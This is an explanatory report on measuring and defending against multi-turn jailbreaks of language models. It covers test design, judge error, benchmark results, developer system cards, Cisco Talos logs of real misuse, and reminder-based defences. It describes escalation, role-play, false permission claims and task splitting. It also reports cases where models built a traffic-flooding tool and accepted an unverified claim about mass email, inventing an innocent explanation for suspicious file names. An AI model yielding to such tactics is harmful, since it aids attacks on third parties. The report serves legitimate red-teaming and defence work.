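Ending the run at the first failure keeps later messages out of the statistics. In the five-turn attacks in *PsychJail*, the median success came at the first turn, so most later turns took place after the attack had already worked. An average over whole conversations would mix the messages that broke the restriction with those sent afterwards.

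Finally, the tester repeats the whole procedure, because the assistant's replies vary at random. If the assistant leaks the word in 10 of 200 conversations, the rate is 5 per cent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The rate at any single turn is less certain because it is based on far fewer failures.

### What one message would miss

Suppose the shop tests its assistant only by asking for the code word in 200 new conversations, and the assistant refuses every time. A customer then moves towards the word in small steps, and at the sixth turn the assistant gives it away. A test that sends each message in a new conversation could not have found this failure, because the sixth message works only after the other five.

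A one-message test would also pass an assistant whose software forgets to resend the operator's instructions after the first reply.

In Owiredu-Ashley's small study, a program held 15 conversations of up to ten turns, one for each pairing of five harmful aims with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four attacks succeeded. Three did so at the first turn, so a one-message test would have found them. Only the fourth needed a second turn, when GPT-5.2 complied with a request it had first refused, after the program presented it as a training exercise. Each pairing was run only once, so the study doesn't show how often these results would recur.

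### Controls for depth and length

Suppose the tester asks for the code word at turn 30 and gets it. To find out whether the rule had lapsed, the shop repeats the request word for word and changes only the turns before it.

A red-team test can place the same request at turns 1, 10 and 30. The tester works on copies of the conversation, as in the 2024 drift experiment, so that one request can't affect the next. The preceding turns should be harmless questions that the assistant answers normally. For comparison, the tester also places the request after 29 turns of a recorded attack in which the rule had held. The harmless version and the attack should have about the same number of tokens as well as the same number of turns.

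In a second set of runs, the tester restates the rule just before the request. If the rule had become less effective because it was far back in the conversation, restating it should return the failure rate to about its turn-1 level. Restating a rule might help even when distance hasn't weakened it, so the tester also needs to try this at turn 1.

These invented results show how often the assistant reveals the word in 200 runs of each kind:

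| What comes before the request | Rule only at the start | Rule restated just before the request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 (2%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| 9 harmless turns | 9 (4.5%) | 4 (2%) |
| 29 harmless turns | 24 (12%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| 29 turns of a recorded attack | 70 (35%) | 52 (26%) |

Harmless conversation alone raises the failure rate from 2 to 12 per cent, and restating the rule removes nearly all of that increase, which is the pattern expected from a lapse. The rise from 4 failures to 9 could be chance, but the rise to 24 is too large for that.

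The recorded attack is as long as the harmless conversation, yet it leads to almost three times as many failures. Restating the rule prevents only some of them. In this invented case, the assistant follows the rule less reliably in a long chat, but the attacker's messages contribute more to the failures than the length does.

Testers need to control for luck separately, by making the same number of tries in new conversations. If each try has a 2 per cent chance of success, 30 fresh requests have a 45 per cent chance of at least one success. If the live attack obtains the word in 60 per cent of its 30-turn conversations, a customer who started a new conversation for each of 30 requests would have done nearly as well.

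Published studies often leave out the control of independent single-turn retries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 35 per cent of the time with one turn and 86 per cent with five, and attributes part of the gain to an erosion of the model's defences. But five independent tries at 35 per cent each would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. Real retries would probably do worse because requests differ in difficulty, but only running them would show how much worse.

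Filler can also leave a model unable to do any task, harmful or harmless, and a low harm score then doesn't show that the restriction held. *When Refusals Fail* padded tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens. In preliminary runs, performance fell markedly from about 100,000 tokens and then quickly approached zero. The paper used the easiest version of its tasks to limit this problem. The shop could check for it by asking its assistant for the opening hours, which are in the same system prompt as the code word. If the assistant can't find those at turn 30, its failure to reveal the code word is weak evidence that the restriction held.

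### Scale's human red team

In 2024, most published defences were tested against automated attacks that consisted of a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, used experienced human testers to attack four of these defences in ordinary multi-turn chats. The study used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

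A tester had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the result was only a partial success, a second tester started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried the request. Finally, GPT-4o had to classify the reply as harmful.

All four defences protected versions of Llama-3-8B. RR and CYGNET act on the model's internal activations, LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even when it is already partway through a harmful answer. These were the success rates:

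| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have used different conditions. The paper's main claim is that humans succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that had reported single-digit rates. In the researchers' figures, the contrast is that sharp only for LAT and CYGNET. Humans stayed well below 70 per cent against RR, and the researchers' automated attacks on DERTA had success rates far above single digits.

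Still, the humans did better against every defence, an early sign that a good score on single-message tests could be misleading. Li, Han and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, with 2,912 attacker messages in total, an average of about 5.4 each.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of using several turns, because the human attacks also differed from the automated ones in other ways. People carried them out, with a choice of randomness settings and up to three testers per request. About 92 per cent of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but testers could use as many as they liked, so the extra turns may not have been necessary. Many of the released conversations still worked after Ha and colleagues merged each one into a single message.

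The transcripts also don't show all the work that went into some of the attacks. Testers reported that triggering the defence once could spoil the rest of a conversation with RR, so they had to restart or branch off from an earlier point. An attack that ends at turn 5 of the final transcript may have followed several abandoned conversations.

### Equal budgets

*MT-JailBench* (May 2026) is a framework for comparing attacks under the same conditions. It splits each attack into five modules:

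- the judge, which scores the replies;
- the overall strategy;
- the generator, which writes the messages;
- refinement, which rewrites a message that failed;
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

A researcher can replace one module and leave the others alone. The benchmark's researchers ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions. They then gave every attack the same limits, with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also checked how many successes remained when three different judges all had to agree. The results for GPT-5 were:

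| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Equal budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

ActorBreaker is the method that other papers call ActorAttack. Chain of Attack led by ten points under its own conditions but fell far behind X-Teaming and Crescendo when all were tested under the same conditions. Foot-in-the-Door needed little of its larger budget, but nearly all of its successes disappeared when the other judges' verdicts were counted. Crescendo rose from last place to second, and it came first on the other three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

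The researchers kept budgets and judges fixed and replaced parts of Crescendo one at a time. Changing the generator reduced the success rate the most, while changing refinement or flow control had more moderate effects. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message based on the replies so far, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that steering the conversation explains their success better than persistence does, although the generators differ in other ways too. Ten interactions are also too few to test whether a model becomes less likely to follow a rule over a long chat.

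Clear reporting mostly solves the problem of unequal budgets. A report should give the limits on turns, retries, restarts and total interactions, and the number of strategies the attacker could try. An operator can then compare that budget with what a real customer could do. If the shop's software allows unlimited new chats, a test without restarts understates the risk.

### Varying the number of turns

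Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection, *MultiBreak*, from scripted attacks. It contains 10,389 conversations of two to six attacker messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. They trained models to write the scripts, tried them on several open models, and retrained the script-writing models on the scripts that worked. They generally included a script only if it succeeded in at least three quarters of the combinations of model and judge. High success rates on *MultiBreak* therefore partly reflect this selection and don't estimate how often a typical attacker would succeed.

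In a comparison by Song and colleagues, the advantage of multi-turn scripts over single messages grew with the number of turns. But a different program had written the single messages, and each length had its own set of successful scripts. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. Some of these categories probably came out worst partly by chance, which would exaggerate the gain.

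A smaller experiment gives a better idea of the effect of length. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from outside the collection and sent them both in their original form and as scripts of two lengths:

| Model | One message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

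Turning a request into a conversation helped the attacks on all three models, though it also changed the wording. Going beyond six turns added one or two points on two models and subtracted six on the third. With 50 requests, differences this size could be due to chance. If these models weaken steadily with every turn, the effect over ten turns is too small for this experiment to detect.

Repeating whole conversations made a clearer difference. On the main collection, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68 per cent with one trial per script to 94 per cent with up to ten, according to the same judge.

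### When the judge is wrong

Errors add up in a multi-turn test because the judge can make one at every turn. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, it will flag about 18 per cent of harmless 20-turn conversations. These false alarms can make the rule appear to fail earlier than it does. Even a string comparison can raise a false alarm. If the code word is "maple", a reply about maple tables would trigger it.

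When Li, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o check every reply in a conversation and flagged the whole conversation if any reply looked harmful, false positives risked inflating the success rate. They therefore used GPT-4o only to reject successes that human reviewers had already accepted.

Missed failures have the opposite effect, and judges make very different mistakes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 83 per cent of *MultiBreak* attacks on the DeepSeek model as successful, while GPT-4o-mini rated 27 per cent as successful. People who checked a sample of that model's replies agreed with Llama Guard on 77 per cent of them and with a GPT judge on only 13 per cent.

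Even 77 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Llama Guard's κ on these replies was 0.145, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 73 per cent agreement. Nearly all the replies in the sample were harmful, so a judge that flags most replies will usually be right. Llama Guard also flagged 60 per cent of the few harmless ones.

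The turn at which a rule fails also depends on the score that counts as a successful attack. If a model's replies score 2, 3, 4 and 5 for harmfulness over four turns, the rule fails at the third turn when a 4 is enough, and at the fourth when only a 5 counts. Owiredu-Ashley required at least two of three judges to give a score of 4 or more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* counts only a 5, which leaves out replies that help an attacker without fully meeting the request.

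To limit these problems, testers can set the threshold beforehand, have several judges score the same replies, and have a person confirm the first failing turn. They should also have people check a sample of the replies that the judge passed, from late turns as well as early ones. The judge needs enough of the conversation to detect a failure that emerges over several replies. Owiredu-Ashley's judges received only the current reply, so they could have missed such failures.

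### When the tester gives up or drifts

An automated tester is usually a language model with restrictions of its own. In Owiredu-Ashley's early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to write an attack. A model trained for the job refused far less often, but still declined three times during the final experiment, all in conversations with Gemini. When the tester refuses, the target receives no message, so counting that turn as one the target survived makes it look safer than it is.

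The trained model also drifted from its instructions. Long tests are meant to detect this drift in the target, but it can affect the tester first. In trial conversations of up to 30 turns, the trained model gradually abandoned its aim after about 15 turns and began to copy the friendly tone of the model it was supposed to attack. Eventually it thanked that model for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to training on single messages and to the growing amount of polite text in the conversation.

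Suppose the shop's assistant fails 5 per cent of the time when someone really tries to get the word. Over ten real attempts, the risk of at least one failure is 40 per cent, but if the tester stops really trying after the fifth turn, the shop will measure only 23 per cent. The failure rate will also seem to drop to zero halfway through, as if the assistant had become more resistant. Owiredu-Ashley's unsuccessful conversations did settle into steady refusals in the later turns. The models may have recognised a persistent attacker, but a tester that got worse at asking could have produced a similar pattern.

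Owiredu-Ashley cut the conversations to ten turns and told the tester that it had limited turns and must not mirror the other model's tone. For longer tests, the proposed remedy is to train the tester on multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues checked their scripts for drift by measuring how similar in meaning each one was to the original request, and discarded those below a fixed threshold. The average similarity was 0.83 for scripts of two to six turns and 0.78 for longer ones. The shop could run a similar check on every message and exclude turns without a real attempt from the failure rate.

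Human testers also give up. When someone runs out of time at turn 8, the shop can have another person start over, as Scale did after partial successes. It can still record the first run, but only as showing that the rule held for eight turns.

### What a pass shows about longer conversations

Suppose all 200 conversations reach turn 20 without a leak. When n independent runs produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The shop can therefore expect fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such conversations to leak the word, as long as real customers try no harder than the tester did.

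This estimate covers only the first 20 turns. If the failure rate were the same at every turn, the 4,000 safe turns would suggest that it is below about 0.075 per cent, but the risk over 200 turns could still be as high as 14 per cent. A test that stops at turn 20 also can't show that the rate stays the same afterwards. For example, the shop's software might start summarising the conversation at turn 60 and drop the rule, and none of the 200 runs would have been long enough to detect this.

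In Salmani and Lewis's hostile conversations, the models' replies kept getting less safe long after the sixth, so a short test can miss much of the decline. For the first six replies, Salmani and Lewis generated two continuations at every step and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, and they repeated this ten times. Even this thorough search did not measure how much further safety would fall. The number of paths doubles with each further message, so they could follow only a sample of paths in the long conversations.

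Failures found in short conversations carry over to longer ones, because adding turns can't lower the chance of at least one leak. Passing a short test doesn't show that the rule will hold in a longer conversation, so the shop can either test up to the longest conversation its software allows or limit customers to the length it has tested.

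## How current models hold up in tests and in real misuse

Much of the evidence on patient attacks comes from small open models, or from commercial models that their developers have since replaced. Tests from 2026 cover newer models. Multi-turn attacks had some success against every model tested, but success rates varied enormously between models.

### Cisco's test of 15 commercial models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. The multi-turn part had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The models ran without an operator's system prompt or an outside filter, so the results mostly concern trained refusals rather than rules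 like the shop's.

These are the attack success rates for seven of the models. SC Media supplies the single-prompt figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Micro.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
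| Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The single-prompt rates in the first column are a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but worse in conversation, and Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of the single prompts yet had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. The larger model in a family wasn't always safer either. The Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4 had multi-turn failure rates of about 12 per cent, half that of the full model.

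The multi-turn samples are fairly small, averaging 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. If all the attacks on GPT-5.4 were independent, the margin of error on its rate would be about four percentage points. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as nine points. The jump from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent is too large to be due to chance under either assumption, but the order of the models between 8 and 16 per cent is uncertain.

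Conley and Chang also chose many of the prompts because they had high success rates, so the results don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They took the verdicts on success from Cisco's existing test records and don't say how many came from people rather than an automated judge. This matters because judges can disagree widely about the same replies.

### Would retrying explain the gap?

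An average conversation in Cisco's test contained 4.8 attacks. If each had independently succeeded at GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate of 2.7 per cent, about 12 per cent of conversations would contain a success. The reported multi-turn rate is twice that, which suggests that the conversation helped the attackers by more than giving them extra tries.

This is only a suggestion, because the 24.7 per cent is a share of attacks, not conversations, and Conley and Chang don't say how many messages an attack contains. If an attack is a single message, retrying can't explain any of the rise, because sending more messages doesn't change the average success rate per message. If an attack runs over several messages, each may be a separate try. Ten independent tries, each with a 2.7 per cent chance of success, would produce GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate, and about five at 3.6 per cent would produce Claude Opus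 4.6's.

The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks may also differ in difficulty, and the Amazon models' results strongly suggest that they do. Someone with several tries at a request should succeed at least as often as someone with one, yet Nova Micro's rate fell by more than half under multi-turn attacks. Either those attacks had harder aims or their messages were weaker than the single prompts. A difference that large could also explain part of GPT-5.4's increase. To find out, Cisco would have to put the aim of each multi-turn attack in a single prompt and send that prompt as many times as the attack had messages.

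Steering has a less clear advantage in Conley and Chang's breakdown by strategy than in earlier experiments. Of the five families of attack they report on, gradual escalation in the style of Crescendo had the lowest success rate averaged over all the models, 20.0 per cent, and role-play had the highest, 29.9 per cent. The family closest to retrying, in which the attacker reframes a refused request, fell in between. In the experiments by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, by contrast, escalation did far better than asking again. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because reframing can change a request much more than the slight rewording used in those experiments.

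The target model mattered far more than the attacker's strategy. Within every family, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

Prompt extraction, in which the attacker tries to make a model disclose its instructions, is close to the shop's problem. Of 75 such attacks, 31 succeeded, a much higher rate than in some other categories, such as bomb threats, where 2 of 54 succeeded. Each model faced only five prompt extraction attacks, which is too few to show which models resist them best.

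### The effect of reasoning mode

Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice in the table because Cisco tested it with its reasoning mode off and on. In reasoning mode, the model works through a problem in writing before it replies. With all else equal, turning it on lowered the multi-turn rate by 45 percentage points, from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent, but lowered the single-prompt rate by only ten points.

Reasoning may help more in conversations because it gives the model a chance to connect earlier messages with the latest one. Conley and Chang didn't test that explanation, and they compared the two modes on only one model. A model can also recognize harm and still comply, so working out the attacker's aim wouldn't ensure a refusal.

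A safety score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" means little to an operator unless it comes with the reasoning setting used in the test. Reasoning is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

Cisco concludes from the study that the "security perimeter has to move outside the model", and says the findings inform products such as its own Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails around a model reduce the risk without removing it. But the study measured models without guardrails, so it can't show how much such products help. Cisco also calls multi-turn vulnerability a structural property of current models. That is fair if it means that no model had a rate of zero, but the three Amazon models are counterexamples if it means that models are generally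 weaker in conversation than against single prompts.

A later report, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations. The headline mentions success rates of 88 per cent. That figure matches the overall rate for Grok without reasoning in the May study, which covered many kinds of harm, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for biological weapons. Five turns are also too few to test attacks that rely on waiting.

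### Newer models over ten turns

Wei and colleagues, whose replay experiments measured how much of a conversation an attack needs, also tested several models from later in 2026. They used two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each conversation ran for five turns, with up to five more if the attack hadn't succeeded. GPT-4o scored the replies on a five-point scale, and only the top score counted as a success.

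GPT-5.6 Luna failed on 13.8 per cent of the requests within five turns of X-Teaming. Continuing the unsuccessful attacks for another five turns raised the total to 22.0 per cent. But the model failed in only 13 of these 137 continued conversations, or 9.5 per cent, a lower rate than in the first five turns.

The same calculation for four of the newer models gives these failure rates:

| Model | X-Teaming, turns 1–5 | X-Teaming, turns 6–10 | ActorBreaker, turns 1–5 | ActorBreaker, turns 6–10 |
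|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 3.7% | 13.2% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight comparisons the rate was lower in the second half, and in the other it was one point higher. The models' resistance shows no sign of weakening over ten turns. But the easiest requests drop out early, which could hide some weakening, and ten turns is short compared with the 50 that Robinette and colleagues tested.

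Wei and colleagues also tried continuing unsuccessful conversations from a shortened history instead of the full one. The shortened history worked better for the attacker on all six models they tested and with both attacks. With X-Teaming against GPT-5.6 Luna, the final success rate was 33.9 per cent with the shortened history and 22.0 per cent with the full one. This counts against the idea that accumulated text makes a model easier to attack, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The full histories included turns that had gone badly for the attacker, and finding the right place to cut took additional replays.

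The difference between GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.8 per cent and GPT-5.4's 24.7 per cent doesn't show that OpenAI's models have improved, because the requests, attacks and judges were all different. GPT-5.6 Luna also isn't OpenAI's most capable model.

### What the developers report

OpenAI released its more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories".

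OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers probe the model, read its answers and change their strategy over several turns. OpenAI reports the result for different numbers of allowed attacks, and Astra passes at a given number only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This scoring is suitably strict, since a single lapse can defeat the defence. Astra did better than earlier models, and it hadn't merely learned to recognise the attackers, because they were quite different from those in its training.

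But the budget counts attacks rather than turns, so the curve shows how much an attacker gains by trying again, not whether turn 30 is more dangerous than turn 3. Like Cisco's test, this one measures the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI's tests of the instruction hierarchy are closer to the shop's case, because a user tries to override the operator's instructions. Astra followed the operator's instructions in 99.99 per cent of these tests. If that rate applies to each try, a customer would need about 7,000 independent tries for a 50 per cent chance of getting the code word. The figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so a person who tries different attacks might succeed more often.

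In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI says the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can exaggerate the newer model's advantage. For example, the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests came from programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly.

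OpenAI has also acknowledged instruction drift in its own systems, writing in July 2026 that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", where a rollout is one run of an agent on a task. After OpenAI trained for this ability, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. The problem arose without an attacker, in ordinary work for users who wanted the agent to follow its instructions. If training can reduce the drift, the length of a run alone doesn't determine how far a model drifts.

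Anthropic makes more modest claims in the system card for Claude Opus 5. It says the model behaved in line with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn tests, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable where harm was a concern. A new multi-turn test on election integrity produced fewer failures than before. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, the model handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's own chat product, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than in the bare version that developers use. Rules in a system prompt therefore still had some effect after several turns, which is mildly encouraging for the shop.

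Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, but more likely to raise concerns about the purpose of a request early in a conversation. This could help against gradual escalation, because an early objection leaves the attacker fewer helpful replies to build on.

Each company wrote its own tests and chose its own attackers, so these results can't rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's.

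### What attackers' logs show

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of how some attackers had actually used AI models. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of their users' prompts, and Talos had collected logs and related files from the computers of people who used these tools for crime or to hunt for software vulnerabilities.

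The methods Talos found were simple. One of the most common was to claim permission. Users said that the target was their own equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report flaws. Models often accepted these claims without proof. Another effective method was to split risky work across several sessions and files, the decomposition that researchers had already studied in tests.

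Some users wrote their claim of permission into a file that the assistant reads at the start of each session. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, describes a fraud operator who had the model treat every target as approved in advance. This method is almost the reverse of waiting for a rule to lose its influence, because the attacker's text has a fixed place, much like a system prompt, and the model rereads it every session.

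Mascellino also describes Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. Like other divided attacks, it didn't depend on a lapse by any agent.

Two of the cases that Talos describes involve long exchanges. In the first, a user with little programming skill said they were testing the defences of a home network, and a model built them a tool for flooding servers with traffic. The model began to object as the real purpose became clearer, and it kept objecting when the user insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines. By then it had already delivered a working tool, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The safeguard was weakest at the start of the conversation and grew stronger as more evidence came in.

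In the second case, by contrast, the model gave in. A user was sending test emails to tens of millions of addresses, and the model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user argued, then claimed that the recipients were old customers. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection, and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere. The user's new claim is enough to explain the change, without supposing that the model had lost track of the rules.

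These logs can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many other attempts failed or never reached Talos. The logs also come from people who were careless enough to leave files behind. Talos belongs to Cisco, so the largest of these tests and the main evidence of real misuse come from the same company.

### Has anyone seen an attacker wait?

Talos does not list waiting for a model to forget its rules or filling a conversation with unrelated text among its methods. The closest example is the traffic-flooding case, where the user repeated the same assurances for a long time. As far as Talos could tell, the model kept objecting.

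Attackers might not bother with a 30-turn attack if a one-line claim that they have permission often works. They also have little reason to wear down a model that refuses if they can switch to another. When a model refused one user's request, the user moved to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

Waiting would also be hard to spot in a log because, unlike a false claim of ownership, filler looks like ordinary work. A reader can't tell whether someone spent an hour on harmless questions to weaken a rule or because they wanted the answers. The Talos logs also come from coding tools, so they wouldn't include a customer's attempt to get a discount code from a shop's assistant. The shop or its provider would have that transcript.

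Those companies could look for the pattern by finding requests that a model refused and the same user repeated much later in the same conversation, then comparing how often the repeats succeeded after long and short stretches of harmless talk. A higher rate after long stretches would be evidence that models in real use become less likely to follow their rules as a conversation goes on, though it wouldn't show that the user had planned the delay.

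## Defences that restore the rule or read the whole conversation

A reminder can help the shop's assistant if its rule has less effect after a long conversation. It helps less against a customer who steers the assistant towards the code word or pieces the word together from hints. The shop needs a better-trained model, a secret that the model doesn't have, or a monitor that reads enough of the conversation to notice these attempts.

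### Repeating the rule

The simplest remedy is to repeat the system prompt during the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues, who measured instruction drift in 2024, inserted it before some of the user's messages without showing it to the user.

In the invented attention head described earlier, a 200-token system prompt held 34 per cent of the attention weight once the conversation contained 7,800 other tokens. One extra copy would raise the prompt's share to 51 per cent, if its tokens scored as highly as the original ones. A copy before each of 40 messages would raise it to about 95 per cent, but the copies would take up slightly more of the context window than the conversation. The shop's software assembles the text anew for every reply, so it can avoid most of this repetition by adding one reminder before the latest message and leaving it out the next time.

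Split-softmax, the method that Li, Liu and colleagues proposed, changes the attention weights and leaves the text alone. If the system prompt's share of the weight is π, the method raises it to πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Each token's weight α changes as follows:

- for a token in the system prompt, α′ = α × πᵏ / π;
- for any other token, α′ = α × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π).

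The new weights still add up to 1. At k = 1 nothing changes, and a smaller k raises the prompt's share more. With k = 0.5, a prompt share of 34 per cent becomes √0.34, or about 58 per cent. Each prompt token's weight grows by a factor of about 1.7, while every other token keeps about 63 per cent of its weight.

The 95 per cent share at the start of the invented conversation would rise only to 97 per cent. Split-softmax therefore helps most when the prompt's share is low, but the share still falls as the conversation grows. The formula sets no minimum share, because πᵏ approaches zero as π does, although Leins and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing one.

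More weight on the system prompt leaves less for everything else, including the customer's question. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this effect by giving LLaMA2-chat-70B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, in the middle of a conversation. They compared split-softmax with repetition and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. With all three methods, the model lost more accuracy on MMLU as it followed the prompt more closely. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax made the model follow the prompt at least as well as the other two methods did.

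When the researchers matched the methods by how much they lowered MMLU scores, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better late, a difference the averages hide. Classifier-free guidance was very effective at the first turn but not in longer conversations. Because patient attacks take many turns, the shop would have reason to prefer repetition, which also works with a commercial model whose attention weights it can't access. But this comparison covers one old model and five system prompts.

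### When to remind the model, and of what

A reminder can be given on a fixed schedule or only when the model starts to drift, and it can repeat the instructions in full or just refer to them. Leins and colleagues compared these options in September 2026, in the experiment where four models played a student with ADHD. Of its 1,200 conversations, 200 had no reminders, and the rest received one of five treatments.

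On the fixed schedule, reminders followed turns 4, 8 and 12 of the 14. On the adaptive schedule, a reminder could follow turns 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, but only if the symptom rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. The reminder was either the complete persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. In a fifth treatment, which used only the adaptive schedule, a separate model compared each symptom's rating with its starting value and wrote a short instruction about what to correct. Every reminder stayed in the text for one reply.

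| Reminder | Schedule | Median number sent | Slower decline than with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 35% |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 4 | 38% |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 3 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Adaptive | 5 | 27% |
| Specific correction | Adaptive | 3 | 87% |

Every type of reminder slowed the drift without stopping it. Even with specific corrections, the average rating fell from 26.6 to 18.9, compared with a fall from 27.5 to 7.6 without reminders. Adaptive timing had no significant advantage overall and didn't reduce the number of reminders. By the time a rating has moved far enough to trigger a reminder, some of the drift has already happened.

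When Leins and colleagues pooled all the conversations, the full persona did somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was not significant within either of the two persona strengths they tested. Specific corrections had a much larger advantage, but the test favoured them because the model that wrote them received ratings for the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. It could therefore correct the student on exactly what the judges would rate.

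The benefit of a reminder also seems to be brief. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points over stretches without a reminder and moved by less than 1 point over stretches with one, although the stretches without a reminder include the steep fall at the start, which exaggerates the contrast. The shop's rule is one sentence long, so the shop can restate it before every reply without first detecting drift. It should restate the rule itself rather than tell the assistant to remember its instructions. How well this works against an attacker is less certain, because nobody in the persona study was trying to make the student break character.

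### Training on whole conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that instruction drift occurs because developers trained models to continue text or to give one good reply, then deployed them in open-ended conversations. If that is right, training on longer conversations should help. Leins and colleagues cite an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding models for staying consistent with a persona over many turns reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent. OpenAI's report that its model stayed within its instructions for longer after training is further evidence that training can help.

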